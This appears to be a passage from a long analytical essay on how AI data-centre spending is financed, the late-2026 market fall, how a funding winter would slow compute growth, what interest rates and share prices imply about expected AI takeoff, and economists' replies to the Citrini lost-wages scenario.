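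Shareholders supplied money too. Realtid reported that ECB staff estimated initial public offerings in the United States would raise about $212 billion in 2026, up from $44 billion in 2025. Anthropic's offering in November was the largest ever. Meta planned to raise a record $97.5 billion, which worried shareholders who did not want their stakes diluted.

Revenue at the leading AI developers was large by then, though much smaller than the industry's capital spending. Press reports based on unnamed sources put OpenAI's annualised revenue near $70 billion in September 2026 and Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. Nvidia, which sells the chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion in a single quarter. At that rate, it takes in as much in four months as OpenAI and Anthropic together do in a year. The hyperscalers also buy Nvidia's chips for their own products, so the two developers' revenue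 doesn't have to cover all of those sales.

### Circular and fragile financing

Some of the money comes from suppliers themselves. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer or guarantees its debts, and the customer buys the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI company, which spends the $10 billion on chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although the money was originally its own. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chipmaker has in effect spent $3 billion on shares that may not be worth $10 billion.

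Circular financing makes sales figures less informative, even though the chips are real and so is any progress the AI company makes with them. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such financing makes it hard to gauge underlying demand.

Circular financing also makes the companies depend on one another. Nvidia has invested in its customers and backed loans for their data centres. If its share price falls or its managers become cautious, its customers lose funding, and Nvidia loses the sales that the funding would have paid for. Nvidia has since said that it will be "disciplined and selective" about such support, Croucher reported. Broadcom has promised to back Anthropic's leases of its chips. Of the five major chipmakers that Reuters examined, Broadcom pays the widest premium on its bonds.

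In *Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the Levy Economics Institute, Wray (2026) argues that the boom's finances resemble those that led to the 2008 crisis more than those of the dot-com years. The difference matters because a fall in share prices makes shareholders poorer without forcing anyone to default, while a default on a loan can hurt other borrowers. The lender may seize the data centre and sell it cheaply, which lowers the value of similar data centres that other borrowers have pledged for their own loans.

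Chips make poor security for long loans. The ECB found that much of the debt runs longer than the useful life of what it pays for, especially advanced chips. For example, a company might take a ten-year loan at 7 percent, with equal yearly payments, to buy chips that last five years. When the chips wore out, it would still owe 58 percent of the amount it borrowed, and it would also need money for new chips.

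Wray also claims that an AI crash will leave "waste and destruction", unlike the dot-com crash, which left useful networks. This seems overstated, because buildings and grid connections last. Chips lose value faster than fibre-optic cable, but those a bankrupt company sells after one year still have four years of use left, and buyers with cash can get that compute at a discount. Croucher draws a more cautious lesson from the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when many builders failed but demand eventually caught up with the networks. Lenders can therefore lose a lot of money in a crash without the technology being delayed much.

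### How long investors will wait

The essay *Finance and AI Timelines*, published soon after AI 2027, argued that the scenario had investors pouring in money despite very little revenue. It said OpenAI's investors were mostly betting on another Facebook and would tolerate losses until the amounts grew large or a recession arrived, and then demand profits. AI companies would then move staff and chips from research to products, because an agent that answers customers' complaints earns money at once, while a superhuman AI researcher earns nothing until it produces something far more valuable. This shift would slow progress, and the essay said it could happen within 12 to 18 months.

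The essay draws too sharp a line between research and products. A good coding agent speeds up AI research and also sells, so a company under pressure for revenue might keep building it. A reader gave a better reason to expect a slowdown in a reply to the essay. OpenAI was already doing most of what would raise revenue, the reader argued, so cutting research was the main way to improve profits, and much of the research budget is spent on compute. The scenario in AI 2027 depends on the opposite, with experiments taking a rising share of its fictional company's compute through 2027.

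A fall in AI investment could also start a recession. Wray attributes 40 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025 to the AI boom. Much of the equipment is imported, so the net contribution is smaller. Even so, a sharp fall in data-centre construction would slow the economy and reduce spending on advertising and shopping, which provide much of the cash of Alphabet, Meta and Amazon. All three sources of money in the budget constraint would then shrink together.

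### The market fall of November 2026

Falling share prices tested investors' patience in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq composite, a share index with many technology companies, reached a record on October 6 and then began to fall. On November 5 it lost 5.5 percent, while the broader S&P 500 lost 4.4 percent, its worst day since April 2025. The Associated Press, in *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026), linked the drop to expensive borrowing, fears of a bubble and the midterm elections two days before, in which Democratic victories had raised the possibility that governments would pause data-centre construction.

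On November 20 the S&P 500 fell another 3.7 percent and the Nasdaq composite lost its remaining gains for the year, according to the Associated Press' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). The Nasdaq had its steepest weekly fall since 2020. Anthropic had gone public that week, and by November 25 its shares had traded as low as $73.85, 11 percent below the offering price, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). At that price, a company has to sell 12 percent more shares than at the offering price to raise the same sum.

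On the morning of November 25, 2026, the Nasdaq-100, which covers the exchange's largest companies, was briefly 20 percent below its record. Stocks recovered most of the morning's losses by the close, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). On December 4, the Nasdaq composite was about 12 percent below its record but up 4.1 percent for the year, based on figures in La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (2026).

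It is hard to judge AI's earning power from this, because interest rates were rising, a war with Iran had pushed up oil prices, and Nvidia's chief executive left and returned within the month. Nvidia's shares fell even though its results were good. The ECB judged that hyperscalers' earnings had broadly kept pace with expectations.

Some of the funding trouble also came before November. By the end of October, OpenAI had cut its fundraising target and the rating agency S&P Global had lowered its outlook on Meta from stable to negative, as Ma reported in *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street* (2026).

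The bond market shows more clearly who found it harder to borrow. A bond's *spread* is the extra interest it pays over a safe benchmark, given in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Reuters measured how much the median spread widened in the three months to early December.

| Borrower | Rise in median spread (basis points) |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 |
| Chipmakers | 30 |
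| Data-centre projects | 118 |
| Oracle | 178 |
| CoreWeave (unsecured bonds) | 557 |

The rise is trivial for the four companies at the top. An extra 15 basis points on all $279 billion of the year's hyperscaler bonds would cost about $400 million a year, compared with the $191 billion the equipment has to earn. But yields on unsecured bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, were around 17.5 percent. At that rate, $100 of equipment that lasts five years has to earn $32 a year instead of $26.

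Even CoreWeave could still borrow. It planned to avoid further unsecured borrowing at such yields through 2027, but expected to pay only 7 to 7.5 percent on its next loan, which is secured by chips and covers more than 90 percent of the associated capital spending. Lenders were still willing to finance equipment they could seize, but had become much less willing to make unsecured loans.

So by early December the fall had raised borrowing costs for weaker borrowers, while the strongest could still borrow on good terms. The effect on compute may eventually be larger, because data centres take years to build. If a project fails to find a lender in December 2026, the loss of its computing power might not show until 2028.

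### The funding-winter exchange

A reader of *AI 2040* asked how a fall in capital spending lasting several years would affect its scenario. The reader argued that the boom has to survive until AI creates enough value to justify the expense, and that if the returns come late, overcapacity and defaults could bring on a funding winter. The authors replied that this was possible but that they did not expect it. They wrote that AI companies seem close to automating AI research and large parts of office work, and that insofar as this is true, revenue and valuations will keep growing very fast.

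The reply partly assumes what is in dispute, which is whether the money will last long enough. Its claim is conditional, and people can judge how close automation is by testing AI systems, without looking at any company's accounts. But the forecasts that automation is near rest on a compute trend that continues only if the funding does, so they assume the same funding they are used to predict. Investors could keep paying and automation could arrive soon. It is equally consistent for investors to stop paying, for progress to slow, and for the returns to arrive too late to have been worth waiting for.

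Resolving this circularity depends on how much further AI still has to go, a question that *Comments on “AI 2027”* raised. The forecasters' reply is fairly strong if an automated coder arrives in 2027 or early 2028, because it could run on data centres that companies are already building. If an automated coder needs several more years of growth in compute, most of the money is still uncommitted, and the reply gives investors little reason to commit it.

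The reply also assumes too readily that capable AI will bring revenue to the companies that paid for it. Cheaper models from rivals could undercut today's leaders, which is one of the ways the ECB says earnings might disappoint. The ECB also warns that a debt-funded boom can end in losses for creditors even if AI transforms the economy.

Recent revenue partly supports AI 2027. The developers' sales have grown faster than many of its critics expected. Amazon's cloud business was still accelerating in October 2026, and Microsoft forecast strong growth in its own. But OpenAI was falling behind its internal revenue targets for the fourth quarter because of a weak reception for its latest model, GPT-6.2, according to a Wall Street Journal story that dpa-AFX summarised in *Renewed AI Concerns Contribute To Significant Weakness On Wall Street*. One company's bad quarter is weak evidence about demand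 for AI as a whole. It matters more to OpenAI's next round of fundraising, since a company without other profits needs investors to believe in its targets.

### What a funding winter would do to compute

A crash would slow the growth of compute but not reverse it, because the existing data centres would remain. Another reader of *AI 2040* suggested that capex might grow by only 23 percent a year once it exceeded cash flow, in which case compute would grow about 1.6-fold a year instead of doubling.

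In a harsher case, outside finance disappears and the companies can spend only what they earn. Vanguard's figure for spending by the largest cloud companies in 2025, before free cash flow turned negative for most of them, was a little over half of its figure for 2026. This case therefore assumes that worldwide spending falls by half in 2027 and stays at that level in 2028. Dean's forecast had the world's stock of AI compute growing 2.25-fold a year, while a dollar bought 1.4 times as much computation each year.

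On those figures, of every 100 units of compute in use at the end of 2026, companies bought about 56 that year. Half of that year's spending would buy 39 units in 2027 and 54 in 2028. If no chips wear out, the stock would reach 193 units by the end of 2028, compared with 506 if the trend had continued.

Compute would still nearly double during the two-year slump, but that much growth would take only ten months on the trend, so compute would end up 14 months behind. If compute accounts for half of AI progress and algorithms improve as before, AI as a whole would fall about seven months behind. If research on algorithms slows as much as compute growth does, because researchers run fewer experiments, AI would fall the full 14 months behind. A four-year slump would put compute about two and a half years behind.

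A forecaster would want to include these delays, but they are far too short to rule out the later events of a scenario. They are also averages for the whole world. A company that relies on investors could be delayed by much more than seven months, while one with its own profits might benefit, particularly if it could buy a failed rival's chips.

### Who might pay instead

A reader of *Finance and AI Timelines* made this last point in reply to the essay, arguing that if start-ups living on investors' money failed, AI research could continue inside profitable technology companies. Google could carry on alone, and Microsoft and Amazon might rescue OpenAI and Anthropic. The argument is supported by the fact that Google, Microsoft and Amazon could all still borrow cheaply in the bond market in late 2026. Their negative free cash flow weakens it, because a rescuer would be taking on a second company's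 capex while struggling to pay for its own.

The same reader expected the American and Chinese governments to step in if private money ran out, because neither would want to lose the race. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 equals 2.3 percent of GDP, which would be a heavy expense for the United States but one it could afford. But the government would have to borrow at around 5 percent and persuade voters to pay for data centres that many already blame for higher electricity bills. It might prefer to concentrate existing compute in one company, as the White House plans to do in AI 2027.

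If a government pays for the AI race, it can also decide to slow it. The reader noted that a slump would give supporters of an AI pause another chance to press for an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Lenders who refuse to refinance a data centre would be trying to avoid losses, but the delay might give the two governments time to negotiate.

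## What interest rates and share prices say about a coming takeoff

An interest rate is a cost of building a data centre, but it also reflects what lenders expect. Someone who thinks AI will soon make everyone rich, or kill everyone, has little reason to lend money for thirty years at a low rate. So if investors believed a takeoff was close, long-term rates should already be high. Economists disagree about how much to conclude from the fact that they are not.

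### Why expected growth raises interest rates

The relevant rate is the *real* interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. A lender who expects to be twice as rich in ten years will value an extra $100 less then than she does now, so she wants a larger repayment to lend it. Other people want to borrow against the higher income they expect. Firms also want to invest more, because growth makes new equipment more profitable. With less saving and more borrowing, the real rate rises.

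Economists describe the saving side with the Ramsey rule,

r = ρ + γ × g,

where r is the real interest rate over some period and g is the yearly growth of consumption. The symbol ρ (rho) stands for impatience, including the chance of dying before the borrower repays. The symbol γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At a γ of 1, someone who consumes 1 percent more values an extra dollar about 1 percent less. With ρ at 1 percent, the rule gives these rates:

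| Growth per year | Real rate if γ = 1 | Real rate if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% | 21% |
| 30% | 31% | 61% |

The rate on a long loan reflects expected average growth over the life of the loan. If people expected 2 percent growth for ten years and 10 percent for the next twenty, the average would be 7.3 percent, and the 30-year rate would be 8.3 percent at a γ of 1. The 30-year rate should therefore rise when people expect a takeoff, even if it is still ten years away.

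### The argument from low rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to test AI forecasts in January 2023. The US 30-year real interest rate had ended 2022 at 1.6 percent, and no real rate in their data had ever passed 5 percent. They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years.

The test also covers AI causing human extinction. Nobody will be around to spend savings after an extinction, so people who expect one save less, and rates rise. Someone who thinks humanity has a 50 percent chance of dying out within a year would want $20 back on a $10 loan, so that the average repayment is $10. This risk is part of ρ in the Ramsey rule, and a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to the rate. Expecting a disaster that people survive lowers rates, because people save to prepare for it.

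The three economists prefer bonds to shares as evidence because good and bad outcomes from AI both raise real rates but can push share prices in opposite directions. Even a good outcome might lower share prices, because higher interest rates reduce what future profits are worth today.

To quantify the test, they assumed transformative AI has a 15 percent chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth from 1.8 to 30 percent a year. They then calculated how much different forecasts should add to the 30-year real interest rate. The middle column below gives each forecast as an average yearly chance.

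| Forecast of transformative AI, made at the end of 2022 | Average chance per year | Percentage points added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1% | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | 2.8% | 3.1 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.7% | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 12.9% | 13.0 |

The last two columns nearly match because, if transformative AI arrives, the lender is either dead or so rich that the repayment hardly matters to her. Either outcome is like a default to her, and a loan with a 5 percent yearly chance of default has to pay about five points of extra interest. Which outcome happens makes little difference to the predicted rate. In the 45 percent forecast, raising the chance of extinction from zero to 100 percent moves the rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent.

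The evidence that real rates track growth comes from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The periods overlap and the countries' economies move together, so there are fewer independent observations than there seem to be. The academic version of the argument, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), adds professional forecasts for 89 countries and also finds higher real rates where forecasters expect more growth.

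The evidence on how people would respond to expected extinction is indirect. People in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both cases suggest that people who expect to die sooner invest less in the future. But neither case involves everyone dying at once, and the growth data likewise includes no country growing 30 percent a year.

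### Whether investors are paying attention

Bond investors in 2022 may not have thought about AI. Chow and colleagues replied that anyone who knew better could bet against government bonds, and that such bets could earn at least $1 trillion if rates were three percentage points too low. As an example of how much investors can work out, they noted that shares in lithium producers rose 461 percent after the American hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, although the use of lithium in the bomb was secret.

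Betting on a takeoff is harder than betting on lithium. The bet can lose money for years before paying off, and it pays nothing useful if AI kills everyone before other investors change their minds. A believer could instead borrow money and spend it, which works even if the market never corrects. But private investors held about $17 trillion of American government bonds at the time, and a few thousand people taking out bigger mortgages would not move that market.

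By 2026 there was more evidence that investors were paying attention to AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied American government bonds around 30 releases of leading AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, rather than rising as the simple test would require. The average fall was more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and yields were still lower six weeks later. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

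In the simple model, this means that each release made investors expect either consumption growth to be 0.049 points lower or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome to be 0.098 points lower. (With γ at 2, the two have the same effect on the rate.) It would be odd for impressive new models to make people expect less growth, and Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations. The average fall across all 30 releases could also be due to chance when measured over the longer of their two windows, which runs from six weeks before a release to six weeks after.

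### Who buys the bonds

A better explanation may be that bond buyers do not expect to share in the gains from AI. If AI profits go to shareholders while bond buyers fear for their wages, faster AI makes a safe repayment more valuable to them, so they accept lower interest.

Chow and colleagues had anticipated the point about inequality. They argued that the wealthy have the most influence on asset prices, so if they expect to become much richer, their reluctance to save will raise rates even if the gains are unequal. They added that the whole economy could not grow by 30 percent a year without most people benefiting. The reply is strongest if rich investors hold both shares and bonds and spend more as their wealth grows, instead of saving most of what they gain.

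Economic models suggest that AI could either raise or lower interest rates. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, which substantially raises interest rates beforehand. Andrews and Farboodi describe a later model by the same economist in which AI can speed up growth and lower the safe rate, because the gains go to people who own risky assets. They also cite work by Daniel Björkegren, who found that yields fell around releases of closed AI models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. That would make sense if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely.

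Uncertainty can keep rates low even when everyone faces the same prospects. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people's consumption triples over ten years and a 20 percent chance that it halves. On average it rises 2.5-fold. If that rise were certain, the real rate would be about 21 percent with γ at 2 and ρ at 1 percent, but the uncertainty lowers it to about 2 percent. An extra dollar is worth a ninth as much as today if consumption triples and four times as much if it halves, so the less likely outcome has more effect on the rate. Someone who thinks AI will probably make her rich, but might take her job, could reasonably buy a bond that pays 2 percent.

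This example is sensitive to γ. With γ at 1, the gamble gives a rate of about 5 percent instead of 11. The example also depends on a real chance of becoming poorer, because uncertainty about whether growth will be 5 or 15 percent lowers the rate much less.

Extra money can also remain valuable to people as they get richer, if growth brings new things to buy. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the test because economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI produced a treatment that added twenty healthy years to a life, even someone with twice today's income might badly want more money to pay for it.

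Andrews and Farboodi also consider whether AI could make government debt safer, because growth raises tax revenue. Their data give little support to this idea, since the price of insurance against a US default mostly did not change around the releases.

### What share prices add

Shares pay more when companies do well, so they respond to a boom differently from bonds. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use this difference to estimate how likely investors think further AI booms are. The study is National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper 35290.

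The paper starts from the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which it puts at $2.45 trillion for 2024 to 2027, a figure that is partly forecast. For that much equipment to be worth buying, productivity in the AI sector has to rise to about 2.7 times its starting level, a jump the paper calls a boom. For 2028 and 2029, it assumes a 50 percent chance each year that another boom follows. No market price supports that probability, which the paper uses because it represents the greatest uncertainty.

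The yearly chance after 2030 comes from share prices. The return on a share is its dividend yield plus the growth of its dividends. In May 2026 the dividend yield of the S&P 500 was 1.06 percent. The authors take investors' required real return to be about 8 percent, from a 2.7 percent yield on 30-year inflation-linked bonds and a 5 percent premium for risk. Investors must then expect dividends to grow about 7 percent a year. A boom adds 169 percent to productivity, so the yearly chance p solves

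p × 1.69 = 0.07,

which makes p about 4 percent.

This rough estimate treats all dividend growth in the S&P 500 as the result of AI booms. If dividends would grow 2 percent a year without them, the chance falls to 3 percent. If investors require a premium of only 3 percent, the chance falls to 2.7 percent even if all dividend growth comes from booms. The estimate of a 2.7-fold boom also assumes that managers have judged their spending correctly. The paper acknowledges that the spending could be a bubble, or a race in which the companies' expected market shares add up to more than the whole market.

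The more important result is about the safe interest rate and the *equity premium*, the extra yearly return investors require for holding shares. The table gives both in the limiting case where the AI sector has become the whole economy.

| Risk aversion | Safe real rate without booms | With a 4% yearly chance | Equity premium without booms | With a 4% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90% | 5.85% | 0.12% | 1.84% |
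| 3 | 3.63% | 4.16% | 0.39% | 3.53% |
| 6 | 3.10% | 3.18% | 0.92% | 4.51% |

In this case a boom raises consumption by 93 percent, so a 4 percent yearly chance of one adds 3.7 points to average growth. If the extra growth were certain, the safe rate would also rise by 3.7 points. At a risk aversion of 3, which the paper emphasises, it rises by only half a point, because most years have no boom and people who fear risk buy bonds to provide for those years. Shares pay best during a boom, when people are already rich and need the money least, so investors want a higher average return to hold them.

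The simple test would miss most of this growth because it relies on the safe rate. On these figures, a low rate does not show that investors have ruled out a takeoff. This result depends on an assumption about preferences. The Ramsey rule uses γ both for how much people dislike risk and for how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. Wachter and Wachter separate the two, fixing the dislike of uneven consumption at 1 and varying the dislike of risk. At a risk aversion of 1, where the two are equal as in the Ramsey rule, the safe rate rises by almost two percentage points and the simple test regains much of its usefulness.

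The table covers only a 4 percent chance of a takeoff. If people expected one more confidently, at a 50 percent chance, the one-year safe rate would rise by roughly 2.5 points under the same formula, assuming the AI sector is 8 percent of output and risk aversion is 3. Two such years would add less than 0.2 points to the yield on a 30-year bond. Signs of a takeoff in 2028 would therefore show up more clearly in the gap between the interest rate for lending in that year and the rates for the years around it.

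### High share prices that could justify themselves

*Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), by Ricardo Caballero of MIT, examines how very high share prices and very heavy investment could support each other. In the paper, low interest rates result from a successful AI boom.

Optimistic investors first bid up AI companies until the market values their equipment at more than it would cost to replace, which makes it profitable to build more. As companies build, AI does more of the work that people did, and income moves from workers to owners. In the model, workers spend everything they earn, while owners save a larger share as they get richer, and those savings eventually lower the interest rate. A business that earns $6 a year forever is worth $150 at a rate of 4 percent and $300 at 2 percent, so the lower rate can justify the prices that investors paid at the start.

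In the model's long-run equilibrium, the required return is

R = ρ / (1 + θW),

where W is the owners' wealth and θ (theta) is how much they value wealth for its own sake. With ρ at 6 percent, the return is 4 percent when θW is 0.5 and 2 percent when it has grown to 2.

Falling interest rates would not be enough to sustain a much larger stock of capital if each new machine earned much less than the one before, as usually happens when the number of workers stays fixed. AI delays this fall in returns because it adds labour along with machines. Returns hold steady until AI reaches some limit, such as a shortage of data or the slowness of organisations to change. By then, rates may have fallen far enough to sustain the larger stock.

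The economy can therefore end up with either little capital and high interest rates or a lot of capital and low rates. Which outcome it reaches can depend on what investors believe. If they lose confidence halfway, share prices fall, companies stop building, and the wealth that would have lowered interest rates never appears. The investors' pessimism then proves correct, even if the technology is as good as before.

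Timing matters for anyone who uses interest rates as a test. Early in the boom, rates stay high compared with where they will end up, because investment absorbs resources and consumption is growing, and they fall sharply only later. Companies therefore have to pay for much of the construction before funding becomes cheap.

To show how much construction is involved, Caballero quotes an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that announced and planned American data centres could require $8.2 trillion between 2026 and 2032, including power and computing equipment. That is about $1.2 trillion a year on average, or 2.8 percent of GDP. Railways took 2.4 percent in their building boom, and telecom networks 0.8 percent. The model does not produce this estimate or predict whether investors will fund the construction.

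Funding may never become cheap enough. Government deficits use up savings, nervous lenders charge AI companies more, and equipment that becomes obsolete quickly has to earn back its cost sooner. Any of these can rule out the high-capital outcome, and then nothing justifies the optimism. Caballero cites evidence that insurance against default became more expensive as AI-related borrowing grew. A takeoff could itself make chips obsolete faster if AI systems designed better ones every few months. But sufficiently productive AI rules out the low-capital outcome, and the boom then no longer depends on confidence.

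Caballero calls this "a possibility argument" and does not claim that current prices fit it. The model also leaves out unemployment and assumes that companies can sell everything they make, so it does not consider whether demand might weaken as workers' share of income keeps falling.

### Checking a scenario against the markets

*AI 2027* describes a stock market boom and very fast growth, but it gives no interest rates. For readers to check it against bond prices, it would need to state when investors start to expect the takeoff, how likely they think it is, and how they expect their own consumption to change. GDP growth doesn't show how much people consume, because most of the new output could go into factories. To check the scenario against share prices, readers would also need the value of the AI companies, their yearly investment and the return that shareholders require.

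Suppose that at the end of 2027 investors became certain that consumption would grow 30 percent a year for ten years, then 2 percent a year for twenty. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, the 30-year real rate would be 12.3 percent. If the rate rose to that level from 2.7 percent, a bond that makes a single payment after 30 years would lose about 93 percent of its value. Pension funds and insurers hold a lot of long-term bonds, so a scenario with this growth and no trouble in the financial system needs an explanation for the lack of trouble.

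Higher rates would discourage investment in power plants more than in chips. If the return that investors require rose from 10 to 20 percent, chips that last five years would have to earn 27 percent more each year to pay for themselves, while a power plant that lasts thirty years would have to earn 89 percent more. Fast growth would also raise revenue, so construction need not stop. But companies would have a reason to buy chips before power plants, even though AI scenarios require both.

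The 30-year real interest rate was 2.7 percent in May 2026, 1.1 points higher than at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues calculate that a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add the same amount, but the rise is not good evidence that investors see such a chance. Real rates had already climbed two points during 2022, for reasons the economists thought had more to do with inflation, war and central banks. Their model also predicts a rate of 2.8 percent with no chance of transformative AI. One of the three economists, Basil Halperin, gave an interview to the Mercatus Center in March 2026. According to the episode summary of *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Silicon Valley's growth expectations do not yet appear in interest rates.

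If bond investors were confident that AI would soon make them very rich or kill them, the interest rate would probably be higher than 2.7 percent. In the simple model, even if AI accounted for the entire rate, investors would see only about a 3 percent chance of transformative AI each year. They could see a much higher chance at the same rate if they expected other people to get most of the gains, or feared losing their own income.

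A forecaster with short timelines can also answer that investors in government bonds are wrong. But in a scenario like *AI 2027*, AI companies get their money because investors see superintelligence coming. The forecaster would then have to explain why the people who buy AI companies' shares and bonds foresee this when the people who buy government bonds do not.

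## Lost wages and the demand for what AI produces

A lender who finances a data centre is counting on customers to buy what the AI produces. Some of those customers are households, which pay mostly out of wages, and many of the rest are firms that sell to households. If AI takes over much of the paid work, it raises output while reducing customers' income. Whether this can hold back an economy, and AI along with it, depends on what happens to the money employers save on wages.

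### The Citrini scenario

The best-known account of such a slump is Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a fictional memo dated June 2028. Citrini called it "a scenario, not a prediction", but shares in software and finance companies fell after it appeared in February. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

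In the memo, companies begin laying off office workers in early 2026. Profits rise, and the companies spend them on AI. Better coding tools let customers threaten to write their own software, which forces suppliers to cut prices. A software company that charges per employee loses 15 percent of its licences when its clients cut 15 percent of their staff, so it lays off its own workers and spends the savings on AI. In 2027, AI shopping agents start comparing every price, and insurers, travel sites and card companies lose the income they made from customers who never shopped around.

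Many of the laid-off workers find worse jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and newcomers like her push down the pay of people who were already driving. Workers who still have office jobs save more in case they are laid off next. In Citrini Research's memo, a 2 percent fall in office employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. The memo attributes about 75 percent of discretionary spending to office workers. If the 2 percent who lost their jobs had average incomes for office workers and stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by only 1.5 percent. The rest of the drop would have to come from layoffs among the best paid, or from people who still have jobs spending less.

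In the scenario, the economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027. Software companies then default on loans from private lenders. Life insurers hold many of these loans, regulators require them to set aside more capital, and markets crash in November. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 is 38 percent below its peak. House prices in San Francisco have fallen 11 percent in a year, and investors wonder whether the country's $13 trillion of mortgages are safe. The borrowers were good risks when they took out the loans, but many have since lost the salaries they need to repay them. Mortgage arrears are still well below their 2008 level, so a full mortgage crisis remains only a fear in the scenario.

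*AI 2027* almost entirely leaves out the feedback between lost wages and demand for what AI produces. Citrini Research put this feedback at the centre of its story and claimed that it had "no natural brake". Most of the economists who replied thought Citrini had the feedback wrong.

### Where the saved wages go

Economists objected first to Citrini's idea of "ghost GDP", output that never circulates. In Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), Brian Albrecht replied that ghost GDP does not exist, because every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income for someone. If a data centre does the work of 10,000 office workers, its owners receive the revenue. They spend part of it and save the rest, and the savings finance investment.

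Gerard MacDonell, who runs Front Harbor Macro Research, made the same argument from Say's law, the principle that production generates the income to buy what it produces. Cingari (2026), in *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'*, quotes him as saying that this income must go to someone "who is likely to spend it".

Tyler Cowen argued in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* that the owners of AI companies can't earn billions from selling new goods unless prices are low enough for most people to buy a lot of them. He also expected the new products to be so attractive that people would spend on them even after losing their jobs. If spending still weakened, he wrote, the central bank could add money to the economy, and some people would invest it.

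The accounting argument refutes the idea of ghost GDP but doesn't rule out a recession. Suppose a factory makes 100 cars and sells 80. The national accounts count the 20 unsold cars as investment in inventories, so output still equals income. The next month the factory makes only 80 cars and lays people off. Output still equals income, but both are lower. MacDonell's claim that the recipients will probably spend the money therefore matters more than the accounting identity, and that claim could be false.

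Albrecht's stronger argument was that GDP can't rise while every kind of spending falls. In Citrini's memo, consumers cut back while companies invest heavily in AI, which is possible for a time. But GDP also shrinks in 2027, and the memo then explains the government's lost tax revenue in 2028 by saying that "the output is still there" but no longer passes through households. The memo leaves unclear whether the economy produces less, or produces as much as before but for different people.

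### Falling prices and new work

Albrecht argues that prices act as a brake on the spiral. When AI makes a service cheaper to provide, competition lowers what customers pay for it. If a software company loses revenue this way, its customers save that money and can spend it on something else. Lower prices also make laid-off workers' savings go further.

Lower prices don't reduce debts, however. Suppose a household earns $10,000 a month and pays $3,000 on its mortgage, leaving $7,000. If wages and prices both fall by 20 percent, it earns $8,000 and has $5,000 left, which buys what $6,250 bought before. The household can buy 11 percent less even though its wage fell no more than prices did. The lender gains what the household loses, since the same $3,000 now buys more, but lenders tend to spend less of an extra dollar than families with mortgages. This makes Citrini's concern with mortgages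 more reasonable than its idea of ghost GDP. A central bank avoids the problem if it keeps prices in general from falling.

Albrecht also argued that people would still have work to do. Suppose AI is 100 times as good as a person at coding and 10 times as good at personal care. In the time an AI system takes to do an hour's worth of human care, it could do ten hours' worth of human coding, while a person who spends an hour on care gives up only one hour of coding. More coding therefore gets done if people provide the care, although AI is better at both. This principle, which economists call comparative advantage, implies that people can find work at some wage, but it doesn't determine the wage. A former programmer who earns half her old salary as a carer will buy less.

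### Objections about speed, method and consistency

Citadel Securities' *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), a reply by a large trading firm, questioned how fast companies would adopt AI. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users gain less from them. In survey data from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the share of people who used AI at work every day was fairly stable. Unemployment was about 4.3 percent, and job postings for software engineers were up 11 percent from a year earlier. These figures show that no spiral had begun by February 2026, as Citrini Research had itself written, but they aren't strong evidence about 2027.

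The firm also expected rapid automation to raise the price of compute until human workers became cheaper for some tasks. How soon this happens depends on the initial difference in cost. In Citrini's memo, an AI agent that costs $200 a month replaces the product manager, who earns $15,000 a month. The agent's price would have to rise 75-fold to match her salary. If an agent that could really do her job cost $5,000 a month, its price would only have to triple.

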